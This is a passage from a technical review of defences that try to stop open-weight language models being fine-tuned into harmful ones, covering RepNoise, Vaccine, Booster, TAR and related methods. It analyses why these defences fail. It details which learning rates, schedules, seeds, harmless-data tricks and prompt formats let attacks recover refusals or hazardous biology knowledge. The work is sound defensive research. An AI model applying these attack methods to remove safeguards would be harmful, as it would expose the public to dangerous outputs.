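$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_h.$$

This brought the score at release back to 0.05. The harmless term protects the model's general ability, while the second term is still plain gradient ascent.

Both versions leave an attacker a large gradient to train on. If the model gives the correct next token of a harmful answer a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's output score has size $1-p$, which is 0.5 at $p=1/2$ and 0.9997 at $p=1/3{,}000$. So the less likely gradient ascent makes the harmful answer, the harder the attacker's first updates push its probability back up. These updates would achieve little only if the weights had little influence on the relevant outputs, and gradient ascent does not aim for this.

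Rosati and colleagues also found that the adversarial loss changes the model mostly near its output. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes on numbers called activations. The researchers compared weights layer by layer and found the largest differences in the last layers. They then applied the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to estimate the probability of the harmful text at each layer. The adversarial loss reduced this probability mainly near the end of the stack. An attacker would therefore only need to repair the last stage, where the model turns its internal features into words.

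### RepNoise

RepNoise, from the same paper, tries to damage those internal features too. Its argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the model's activations when it reads that text, and $Y$ the harmful output. Gradient ascent reduces what $Z$ reveals about $Y$, but $Z$ may still contain detailed information about $X$, which further training could use. Since the model computes $Y$ from $Z$ and $Z$ from $X$,

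$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z).$$

If the activations revealed nothing about the harmful text, they couldn't support a harmful answer to it either. The defence therefore trains the activations to resemble random noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_h.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is the adversarial loss again.

RepNoise trains on pairs of a harmful answer and a refusal to the same question. A mask excludes the words that the two texts share, so the defence scrambles the harmful answer but not the question. At every layer, the noise term measures the distance between a batch of activations and a batch of Gaussian noise. This distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar the activations are to one another with how similar they are to the noise. RepNoise also computes the harmful loss at every layer, by applying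 the output layer to that layer's activations, and raises it.

The harmful loss can grow large enough to dominate the other terms, so Rosati and colleagues use its logarithm. The gradient of $\log\mathcal{L}_h$ is $\nabla\mathcal{L}_h/\mathcal{L}_h$, so at a loss of 8 the upward push is an eighth as strong as it would be without the logarithm. RepNoise therefore pushes the loss up less strongly as it grows.

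RepNoise's designers expected the defence to last because it changes layers throughout the model, and they have some evidence that it does. When they kept the earliest layers fixed while applying RepNoise, the protection disappeared, but fixing layers 20 to 31 of the 32 made almost no difference. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether a text was harmful. The probe was less accurate on a model defended with RepNoise than on the original model or one trained with the adversarial loss, and a harmful fine-tuning attack did not restore its accuracy.

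However, the argument requires the activations for each harmful text to look like noise, while the noise term only compares a whole batch of activations with a whole batch of noise. A batch can have the same overall spread as noise while each activation still depends on its own text. Harmful and harmless texts could also still be separated along one of the two main directions in the defended model's activations.

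A second gap is that RepNoise's noise term no longer acts once an attack begins. RepNoise alters the activations that the released weights produce on the defender's examples, but an attack changes the weights and so produces new activations. The protection also depended on the defender's data. Rosati and colleagues report that attacks with a different set of harmful questions could break it.

### Vaccine

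Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) designed Vaccine for a fine-tuning service where a customer mixes a small share of harmful examples into a harmless dataset. The provider doesn't know the customer's data in advance, so Vaccine trains only on refusals, and its objective doesn't include the harmful loss.

The idea came from measuring how far an aligned model's activations on the original refusal examples moved after fine-tuning. The distance grew with the share of harmful data, as did the harmfulness of the model's answers. The paper calls this movement "harmful embedding drift" and conjectures that it causes the loss of refusals. The matching trends are weak evidence for this, since a model that stops refusing would probably have different activations anyway.

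Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs its activations. If $\epsilon_l$ is the disturbance added to the output of layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ stands for all of them together, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_s(\theta,\epsilon).$$

The inner maximisation looks for the disturbance of size at most $\rho$ that hurts the refusals most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. For small disturbances, the worst one follows the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the activations $e_l$:

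$$\epsilon_l^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}_s}{\|\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_s\|},$$

where the denominator is the size of the gradient over all layers together. Each training step therefore needs two passes through the model, one to find the disturbance and another to train with it in place. This doubles the time per step. It also means storing disturbances, activations and gradients for every layer, and *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) reduces the memory needed by disturbing only selected layers.

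To a first approximation, the worst disturbance raises the refusal loss by $\rho\|\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_s\|$. Vaccine thus makes the refusals less sensitive to changes in the activations, though the model refuses slightly less well at release. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, increasing $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 raised the refusal loss before fine-tuning from 0.0040 to 0.0077, but lowered the loss after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful from 0.0437 to 0.0089. It also reduced accuracy on the customer's own task from 94.4% to 89.0%.

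The limit of the protection is visible in their own derivation of the drift. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$. The output becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)x = Wx+\Delta W x,$$

so the drift is $\Delta W x$. Training with a given $\rho$ prepares the refusals for drift in any direction, but only up to that size. The attacker determines how large $\Delta W$ becomes, and more steps or a higher learning rate can make it larger. Vaccine also does nothing to the harmful knowledge in the model or to the gradient on harmful answers.

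A small $\rho$ is a reasonable choice for a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the learning rate and can screen for datasets with a high share of harmful examples. It is no longer a reasonable choice once the weights are public.

### Booster

Booster came from the same three researchers and two colleagues, who this time assumed that the defender also has harmful examples. It acts on the attacker's update directly:

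$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)+\beta\left[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta-r\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|}\right)\right].$$

The last term is the harmful loss after one simulated attack step of length $r$. The bracket is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, and Booster penalises this drop. For small $r$, the drop is about $r\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\|$, so the penalty favours a small gradient of the harmful loss, much like the flatness penalty in Antibody.

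Every training update combines three gradients: the gradient of the refusal loss, the harmful gradient at the current weights, and the harmful gradient after the simulated step. The update subtracts the third from the second. The exact derivative also contains a term involving curvature, which Huang and colleagues leave out because it takes a lot of computation. Leaving it out should matter little when the simulated step's length $r$ is small, because the omitted term shrinks in proportion to $r^2$, while the difference between the two harmful gradients shrinks only in proportion to $r$.

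Booster is the clearest counterexample to the claim that these defences only raise the starting loss. After alignment training, its harmful loss was 1.74, less than half the 3.92 that ordinary refusal training produced. If the two models were equally trainable, Booster's would be easier to attack. With a lowest possible loss of zero and a target loss of 0.5, the step-count formula gives about 40% fewer attack steps for Booster.

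The opposite happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on data that was 10% harmful. The ordinary model's harmful loss started higher but fell steeply, while the Booster model's fell slowly. After 2,000 steps, the ordinary model's loss was well below the Booster model's. The Booster model also gave fewer harmful answers. Booster had made this attack less effective at reducing the loss, as it was designed to. Huang and colleagues call the Booster model's low starting loss strange and offer only a conjecture about its cause.

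However, the penalty depends only on how the harmful loss changes within a distance $r$. Suppose that moving a distance $x$ in the attack direction lowers the harmful loss by $0.1x+x^2$. With $r=0.1$, the value in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty would be only 0.02, which looks like strong protection. But an attack that moved a distance of 1.5 would lower the loss by 2.4.

By a rough calculation, a simulated attack of length 0.1 can be only as long as two or three real steps at the learning rate used in the paper. An adapter of rank 32 on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has about 17 million trainable parameters. If an optimizer moves each of them by $10^{-5}$, the step has length $10^{-5}\times\sqrt{17\text{ million}}$, or about 0.04. The slow fall over 2,000 steps shows that the effect can extend much further than the simulated attack, but the objective doesn't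 require it to.

Simply simulating a longer step does not work either. With $r=0.5$ instead of 0.1, Booster stopped protecting the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a long step no longer resembles real fine-tuning and can also make the alignment training unstable.

### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates many small steps instead of one long one. TAR builds on MLAC, an earlier defence for smaller models that trains against simulated attacks by maximising the attacker's loss.

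TAR's objective averages over a set of simulated attacks:

$$\min_\theta\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ means the weights after an attack that starts from $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is a tamper-resistance loss that is low when the attacked model is still safe. The retain loss combines ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

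For hazardous knowledge, the procedure begins with a simple safeguard, which pushes the activations for each hazardous token towards a fixed random vector. The main training phase then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Run a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps from the current weights.
2. At points along the attack, such as every fourth step, compute the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss on separate hazardous text.
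3. Return to the weights from before the attack and update them with these gradients, together with the gradient of the retain loss.

Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the starting weights, because differentiating through all 64 of its steps would take far more memory and computation. They can then apply a gradient computed after the attack directly to the weights before it. This ignores how changing the starting weights would alter the attacker's updates, which is part of what a defender wants to control.

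The choice of tamper-resistance loss was crucial. Following MLAC's approach would mean using the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, which under the fixed-shift approximation amounts to gradient ascent from points along the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode for the first few steps of the simulated attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. This is the failure the trainability explanation describes, and it appeared during the defender's own training, against attacks of only 64 steps.

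For hazardous knowledge they therefore switched to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.76 for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3. At this maximum, the model assigns every token the same probability. TAR rewards high entropy at points throughout the simulated attack, and by the end of training the entropy was high at all of them. The paper's stated aim is to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value" instead of just raising its starting value.

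So Tamirisa and colleagues knew the weakness of a high starting loss and designed TAR to avoid it. TAR also can't rely on a weak error signal at the output. If every token is equally likely, the correct one has a probability of 1/128,256, and the gradient on its score is almost as large as it can be. The flatness has to come from the weights, so that small changes to them don't move the outputs in a useful direction. In the notation of the step-count bound, TAR has to reduce $\lambda$ along the attacker's path.

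The defence seems to succeed for a time. In one 1,000-step attack, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps. The harmful loss then levelled off and never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1/1,100 per token. With LLMU, a defence that doesn't simulate attacks, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range where hazardous knowledge returns.

When Tamirisa and colleagues trained models with TAR, using simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations produced higher and longer plateaus. They also repeated the 1,000-step attack five times with the training data in different orders. The plateau lasted 500 steps in every run, and after that the outcome varied. These two results suggest that TAR reduces trainability on harmful data, but only for a limited number of steps.

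Making the model resistant also reduced its accuracy on unrelated questions. In the biosecurity version, accuracy on the MMLU benchmark's unrelated questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7% at release. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 70.5% to 28.1%, close to guessing, but the initial safeguard had already achieved that. The simulated attacks added some ability to keep it low.

TAR also has a version that protects refusals. It simulates fine-tuning on harmful answers and then applies a preference loss, which is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer. Tamirisa and colleagues note that this need not flatten the harmful loss. A model could learn to give harmful answers more probability and still favour refusals. At release, prompt-based attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against the protected model, compared with 14.7% against the original.

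### Four templates

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by how each represents a future attacker. Besides the methods above, Antibody and MLAC, their list includes five other anchoring defences. VAA disturbs the weights and emphasises safety examples that the model handles badly. SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights while removing knowledge, so that the removal also holds at nearby weights. LoX needs no training and amplifies the main directions in which safety training moved the weights. AntiDote trains against harmful LoRA adapters generated by a second network, and KT-IPA scrambles activations before training against simulated attacks. The remaining three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, are self-destruction defences.

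All fifteen fit four templates. In the table, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathcal{L}_s+\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss of ordinary safety training, including the capability loss.

| Template | Loss to minimise | Defences | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\beta\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Changes $\delta$ within a chosen set $\Delta$ |
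| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\gamma R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA (first stage) | Activations that exist when the defender trains |
| Simulated attack | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\beta R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ are the weights after the simulation | Booster, Antibody, TAR, MLAC, CTRAP, KT-IPA (second stage) | Attacks like the simulated ones |
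| Coupling | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD | Updates for which a trained link between harmful learning and lost capability still holds |

$R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations on harmful text. $R$ penalises the result of the simulated attack that the defender wants to prevent. Booster penalises a large fall in harmful loss, and TAR penalises confident prediction of hazardous text or a preference for harmful answers. CTRAP uses the same template for the opposite purpose and penalises a model that remains capable after the attack.

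Some defences don't fit the templates exactly. Zloczower and colleagues classify AntiDote as bounded perturbation in their tables but discuss it as a simulated attack in the text, and Antibody has features of both. They also say that every defence includes a capability loss, but the published objectives of Vaccine and Booster contain only the refusal loss. The list omits gradient ascent, although the adversarial loss is almost exactly the information-removal template without its purge term.

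Still, the defences share a weakness, because each prepares the model for a limited kind of attacker and nothing maintains the protection after release. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that enough further training will take the model outside the conditions the defence prepared it for. Their conclusion differs somewhat from Wang and colleagues' claim that harmful gradients remain effective, since the templates also allow for gradients that are ineffective near the released weights and become effective later.

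### Why the designers expected this to be enough

A defence trained against a limited attacker might still protect against stronger ones, as machine learning models are expected to handle cases that were not in their training data. The best evidence for this comes from TAR, where training against simulated attacks of 64 steps produced plateaus in the harmful loss that lasted 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that a defender could increase resistance by using more computation.

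Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that combined a phase of harmless training with a phase of harmful training, which raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this type to the simulations, accuracy reached only 29.7% under 500-step attacks of the same type. The defence generalised well to longer attacks of a type included in the simulations, but poorly to a type left out. The researchers present this as proof that a defender can patch weaknesses, but an attacker can look for another weakness after each patch.

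Simulating longer attacks also adds far more computation for the defender than for the attacker. A defender who simulates one 64-step attack per update runs 48,000 attack steps over 750 updates. Simulating 500-step attacks would raise that to 375,000, while the attacker runs the 500 steps only once.

The designers' expectations make more sense given the attackers they had in mind. Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine and Booster for fine-tuning services, where most of the customer's data is harmless. Even in that setting, they say that defences applied during alignment commonly let harmfulness rise as the share of harmful data grows. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with a limited compute budget, for example 500 steps, and wrote that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, which mainly increases the resources they need at first. Rosati and colleagues count a defence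 as working if the attacker would need more steps than their budget allows.

By these standards, a long enough delay counts as success. The delay each defence provides has to be measured experimentally, because none of the four templates contains a quantity that predicts it.

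## What larger learning rates do

The attacker's learning rate partly determines how long a defence delays an attack, so researchers often attack the same defended model at several rates. If the trainability explanation is right, resistance should fall as the rate rises, and the attacked model should stay capable.

### Early sweeps on Llama-2

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) reported such a sweep for Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and LDIFS in *Antidote*. Their own method, also called Antidote, repairs a model after fine-tuning and is unrelated to the AntiDote defence mentioned earlier. A provider applies Lisa and LDIFS during fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, while LDIFS penalises the model when its internal features move away from those of the aligned model. Two of the researchers had also helped design Vaccine and Lisa.

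The experiments used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were school maths problems from GSM8K. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful instructions that a moderation model flags as unsafe.

| Harmful score (%) at learning rate | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
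| No defence | 52.8 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 77.5 |
| RepNoise | 52.5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| Lisa | 52.3 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| LDIFS | 53.2 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 78.5 |

As expected, Lisa and LDIFS were less effective at larger learning rates. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, they kept the harmful score about 15 points below that of the undefended model, but at $10^{-3}$ the gap was under 3 points. Longer training had a similar effect. At $10^{-4}$, Lisa's score rose from 55.4% after one epoch to 75.0% after 40, and LDIFS's rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. The undefended model was already at 76.5% after one epoch.

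Huang and colleagues describe all four defences as sensitive to the training settings, but Vaccine and RepNoise gave little protection even at low learning rates. Vaccine was about 6 points better than no defence at the lowest rate, and RepNoise was within about a point of no defence at the three lowest rates. The models were also poorly aligned to begin with, since the undefended one gave unsafe answers to half of the harmful requests after even the gentlest fine-tuning.

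The maths scores suggest that Lisa and LDIFS worked mainly by slowing all learning, including harmless learning. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the model defended with Lisa solved 5.7% of the test problems, while the undefended model solved 14.0%. At $10^{-4}$, both solved 21.9%, and the defended model's harmful score was only 4.6 points lower than the undefended model's. A provider can't just insist on a low rate, because the customer's task needs a higher one.

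Wang and colleagues attacked with harmful data only, which is closer to what happens to an open-weight model. The five defences in their sweep were Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR and RMU, a method that pushes the activations on hazardous text towards noise. As described earlier, most of these held at $2\times10^{-5}$ and failed from about $8\times10^{-5}$. The attack was a single pass through the 1,000 examples, in batches of four. For comparison, the researchers repeated it on the undefended Llama-2-7b with 20 random seeds:

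| Learning rate | Harmfulness (%) | Average accuracy on four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 |

So the lowest learning rate was too low to fully break even the undefended model in 250 steps. That model was close to its maximum harmfulness by $5\times10^{-5}$, and most of the defended models had broken by $8\times10^{-5}$. The defences raised the learning rate the attack needed, but apparently by a small factor.

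Every attack in this sweep ran for the same number of steps, so the results can't show how a defended model attacked at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ would have fared with more steps. Finding out would require counting the steps until the attack succeeds.

### Counting the steps to recovery

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* does this for ten earlier defences. It trains each model on hazardous biology until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passes 60%, or for at most 510 steps. Nine of the defended models and the undefended baseline are versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each count is an average over three random seeds.

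The table gives the step counts for four of the defences. TAR's cost multiplier is its step count divided by the undefended model's at the same learning rate. RMU and ELM are unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model.

| Learning rate | Undefended | TAR | TAR's cost multiplier | RepNoise | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 | over 510 | over 5.4 | over 510 | over 510 | 120 |
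| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 30 | 126 | 4.2 | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 20 | 76 | 3.8 | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 66 | 3.3 | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 10 | 66 | 6.6 | 33 | 23 | 20 |

TAR appears to prevent the attack at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but not at higher rates. At $10^{-6}$, the TAR model's accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% after about 93. But the TAR model passed 60% after 126 steps at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and after 66 at $10^{-5}$. An attacker who trains the TAR model at $10^{-5}$ therefore reaches 60% sooner than one who trains the undefended model at $10^{-6}$. Raising the learning rate doesn't increase the computation per step.

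TAR still increased the number of steps the attack needed at every learning rate, by a factor of roughly three to seven. These multipliers are imprecise because the step counts are multiples of ten. If accuracy was only checked every ten steps, a count of 20 could mean the model crossed the threshold anywhere from step 11 to step 20, and the true multiplier at $10^{-5}$ could be anywhere between about 3 and 6. The apparent dip in the middle of the column may therefore not be real. The column does show a moderate delay, but the attack took so few steps without TAR that several times as many is still a small number.

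It is unclear whether TAR would have held indefinitely at $10^{-6}$. If the product of learning rate and steps to recovery stayed about the same as at slightly higher rates, recovery would take around 630 steps, not far beyond the cut-off. But accuracy had barely begun to rise by step 510. The paper notes that many language models fail to learn at all below $10^{-6}$, so this rate is near the point where updates stop having any effect. Either way, the result does little to help a defender, who can't make the attacker use that rate.

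The other defences show the same pattern. At the lowest learning rate, $10^{-6}$, seven of the nine based on Llama-3.1 stayed below 60% for all 510 steps in every run, so an evaluation at that rate alone would have counted them as successful. At $10^{-5}$, none of the nine lasted longer than 70 steps on average.

The tenth defence, Deep Ignorance, filters hazardous text out of the data before the model is first trained, so there should be less knowledge to recover. It lasted longest, with accuracy still at 47.6% after 510 steps at $10^{-5}$, but at $3\times10^{-5}$ its accuracy passed 60% in 126 steps. It uses a different base model, which doesn't learn effectively below $10^{-5}$, so dividing its step counts by Llama's wouldn't give a meaningful multiplier.

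The multipliers compare models with different starting accuracies, but a low start can't by itself account for TAR's delay. TAR began at 0.290 and had further to go than the undefended model, which began at 0.482. ELM began lower still, at 0.204, but took only 23 steps at $10^{-5}$, almost as few as the undefended model. ELM also illustrates the main claim of the trainability explanation, that a model can start far from the attacker's goal and still get there quickly.

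The benefit of a higher rate shrinks as the rate rises. A thirtyfold increase, from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$, made recovery of the undefended model about nine times faster. In a separate test on BeaverTails, the same increase let an undefended Llama-3.1-8B reach a harmfulness of 0.6 in 40 steps instead of 293, about seven times faster. The step-count formula, in which doubling the rate halves the time, overestimates the attacker's speedup over so wide a range.

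### Seeds, schedules and software

The learning rate is only one of the choices that can decide whether an attack works. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and concluded that it was the first method to prove robust under this kind of testing. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the published TAR and RepNoise models, mostly using attacks that the designers claimed the models could resist.

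Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its designers' own code, data and learning rates, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code kept this order fixed, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The originally reported scores fell within the range of their results. But at learning rates of $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, the most harmful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat after the same attack. When they switched to the widely used Hugging Face training software, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise gave no visible protection.

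TAR's results depended on luck in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$ failed completely and that a third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A defence that fails in one run out of five only delays an attacker, who needs five attempts on average and therefore five times as much compute.

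The training curves suggest why TAR's results varied so much. In the attacks that sometimes failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates broke the model. They then kept the same peak learning rate but approached it more slowly and lowered it gradually afterwards. This removed most of the spike, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

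This suggests that a larger learning rate doesn't always make a stronger attack. TAR seems to have made training unstable near its released weights at rates that an ordinary model tolerates, so smaller first steps worked better. The instability might also explain why TAR took as many steps at $3\times10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-5}$ in the counts above, and varied much more between runs. Still, once training was stable, the gradients on hazardous text reduced the loss as usual, as the trainability explanation predicts.

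Some other findings don't involve harmful gradients. Qi and colleagues recovered most of TAR's WMDP-Bio accuracy by fine-tuning on the harmless text on which TAR's training was designed to preserve performance. In the RepNoise model, 100 harmless examples brought back much of the willingness to answer harmful questions. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but over 45% without further training when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's chat format and judged the full written answers. A later version of TAR fixed this problem. In all these cases the knowledge or behaviour was still in the model, and the defence had only made it harder to see.

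Qi and colleagues also object to judging a defence by its average result over many attacks, since a real attacker would use whichever one works. They suggest the ratings for domestic safes as a better model. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a language model would certify that it can resist a stated range of learning rates and schedules for a stated number of steps. TAR and RepNoise could probably have earned a modest rating.

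### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to avoid depending on a few hand-picked settings. Its search, described earlier, selects the most harmful result among those within the 10% limit on lost accuracy. The search varies several settings together, so it can't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it comes closer to what a determined attacker would do.

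Under this search, most defences made almost no difference. The researchers applied seven of them to each of three models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, SDD and two other defences left the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

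The published version of TAR did better, reducing the worst-case score by 0.12. It also refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the original model. Less capable models get lower StrongREJECT scores, so some of TAR's apparent resistance probably comes from its loss of general capability.

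Hossain and colleagues then gave the defences an easier test, because the designers of several had assumed a weaker attacker. They limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned each defence's settings against it. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both scored 0.56 after the weak attack. With Booster tuned this way, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.07, while Llama-3-8B still scored 0.41. But when they returned to the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, including the Qwen3-8B model that had scored 0.07.

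This gap between weak and strong tests appears across the field. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

### Does a high learning rate just damage the model?

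A large enough learning rate wrecks any model, and a wrecked model may stop refusing harmful requests without being able to answer them usefully. If the attacks in these sweeps succeeded only in that sense, the defences worked despite these results.

The capability figures mostly rule this out. In Wang and colleagues' sweep, the undefended model's average accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.7% at every learning rate, and the defended models that became harmful kept nearly all of theirs. These averages come from multiple-choice tests, which a model can pass even if it writes badly. But Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the undefended model's answers, and at the highest rate it rated 76% of them harmful, close to the classifier's 79.5%.

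In the *Antidote* sweep, the models became more capable as the learning rate rose. The Vaccine model solved 1.8% of the maths problems after training at $10^{-7}$ and 25.8%, its best result, at $10^{-3}$. Its harmful score rose from 46.5% to 77.5% over the same range. The higher rate taught the model maths and removed its refusals without breaking it.

The WMDP-Bio results are even harder to attribute to model damage, because the attacker is trying to raise a score that measures ability. A damaged model's score would drift towards 25%, the score for guessing, but these models rose above 60%. The experimenters also flagged any run in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, more than doubled. None of the ten earlier defences exceeded this limit at any learning rate. The limit is loose, however, because doubling perplexity means adding 0.69 to the average loss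 per token, and a model could become noticeably worse without reaching it.

The objection is reasonable when nobody limits the damage, as when Qwen3-8B's accuracy collapsed. Some of the defended models that Zloczower and colleagues attacked also became more harmful only as they lost capability. But TamperBench still found an effective attack on every model with the accuracy limit applied.

With TAR, much of the damage came from the defence itself. In the preprint of their paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the TAR model on a wider range of tasks before attacking it. Its accuracy was 4.8% on GSM8K, down from 74.4% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 21.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, down from 54.7%. The model often produced nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" An attacker who starts from such a model has less capability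 to preserve, so losing little of it during the attack does not mean that the resulting model is useful. It is fairer to compare the attacked model with the original model, but papers on attacks against TAR seldom report whether the attacks restore the lost capability.

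## What more data and longer training do

An attacker can keep the learning rate the same and use more data or train for longer. Wang and colleagues say that larger harmful datasets, like larger learning rates, can defeat the earlier defences. Their comparison of those defences doesn't test larger datasets, because every attack in it used 1,000 examples and 250 steps. The evidence has to come from other studies, most of which changed several things at once.

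### Examples, passes and steps

"More training" can mean more distinct examples, more passes over the same examples, or simply more steps. An attacker who has $N$ distinct examples and makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $B$ takes

$$T=\frac{NE}{B}$$

steps. Collecting twice as many examples doubles $T$, and so does going through the old ones twice. The step-count formula treats the two alike, since it contains the number of steps but not the number of examples. However, it describes only the loss on the attacker's own data, and the attacker wants a model that answers new harmful requests.

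Repeating the same examples should eventually stop helping the attacker. Once the model gives nearly all its probability to the right tokens of every training answer, the gradient on those answers is close to zero and further passes barely change the weights. New examples still have some loss to reduce, and they make it harder for the model to fit the data by memorising individual answers. Distinct examples should therefore matter most against a defence that lets the model learn the attacker's data but keeps it refusing other harmful requests. Huang and colleagues described this kind of successful defence in their survey.

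An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that, without a defence, adding more harmful examples soon brings an attacker little further gain. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on a mix of harmless Alpaca data and harmful examples at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The model's harmfulness was 5.0% with no harmful examples, 27.5% when they made up a twentieth of the data, and 76.6% when they made up a fifth. Purely harmful data had produced only a slightly higher score at the same learning rate. If the mixed dataset had 1,000 examples, as the purely harmful one did, then 200 harmful examples did about as much damage as 1,000 in the same number of steps.

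### Ten times as many examples

In an early test for the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat and several defended versions of it with 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples, at three learning rates. Each attack made a single pass through the data, so the larger attacks also ran for ten times as many steps, about 1,250 instead of 125 at the paper's stated batch size of eight. The researchers' classifier scored the results from 0 to 1.

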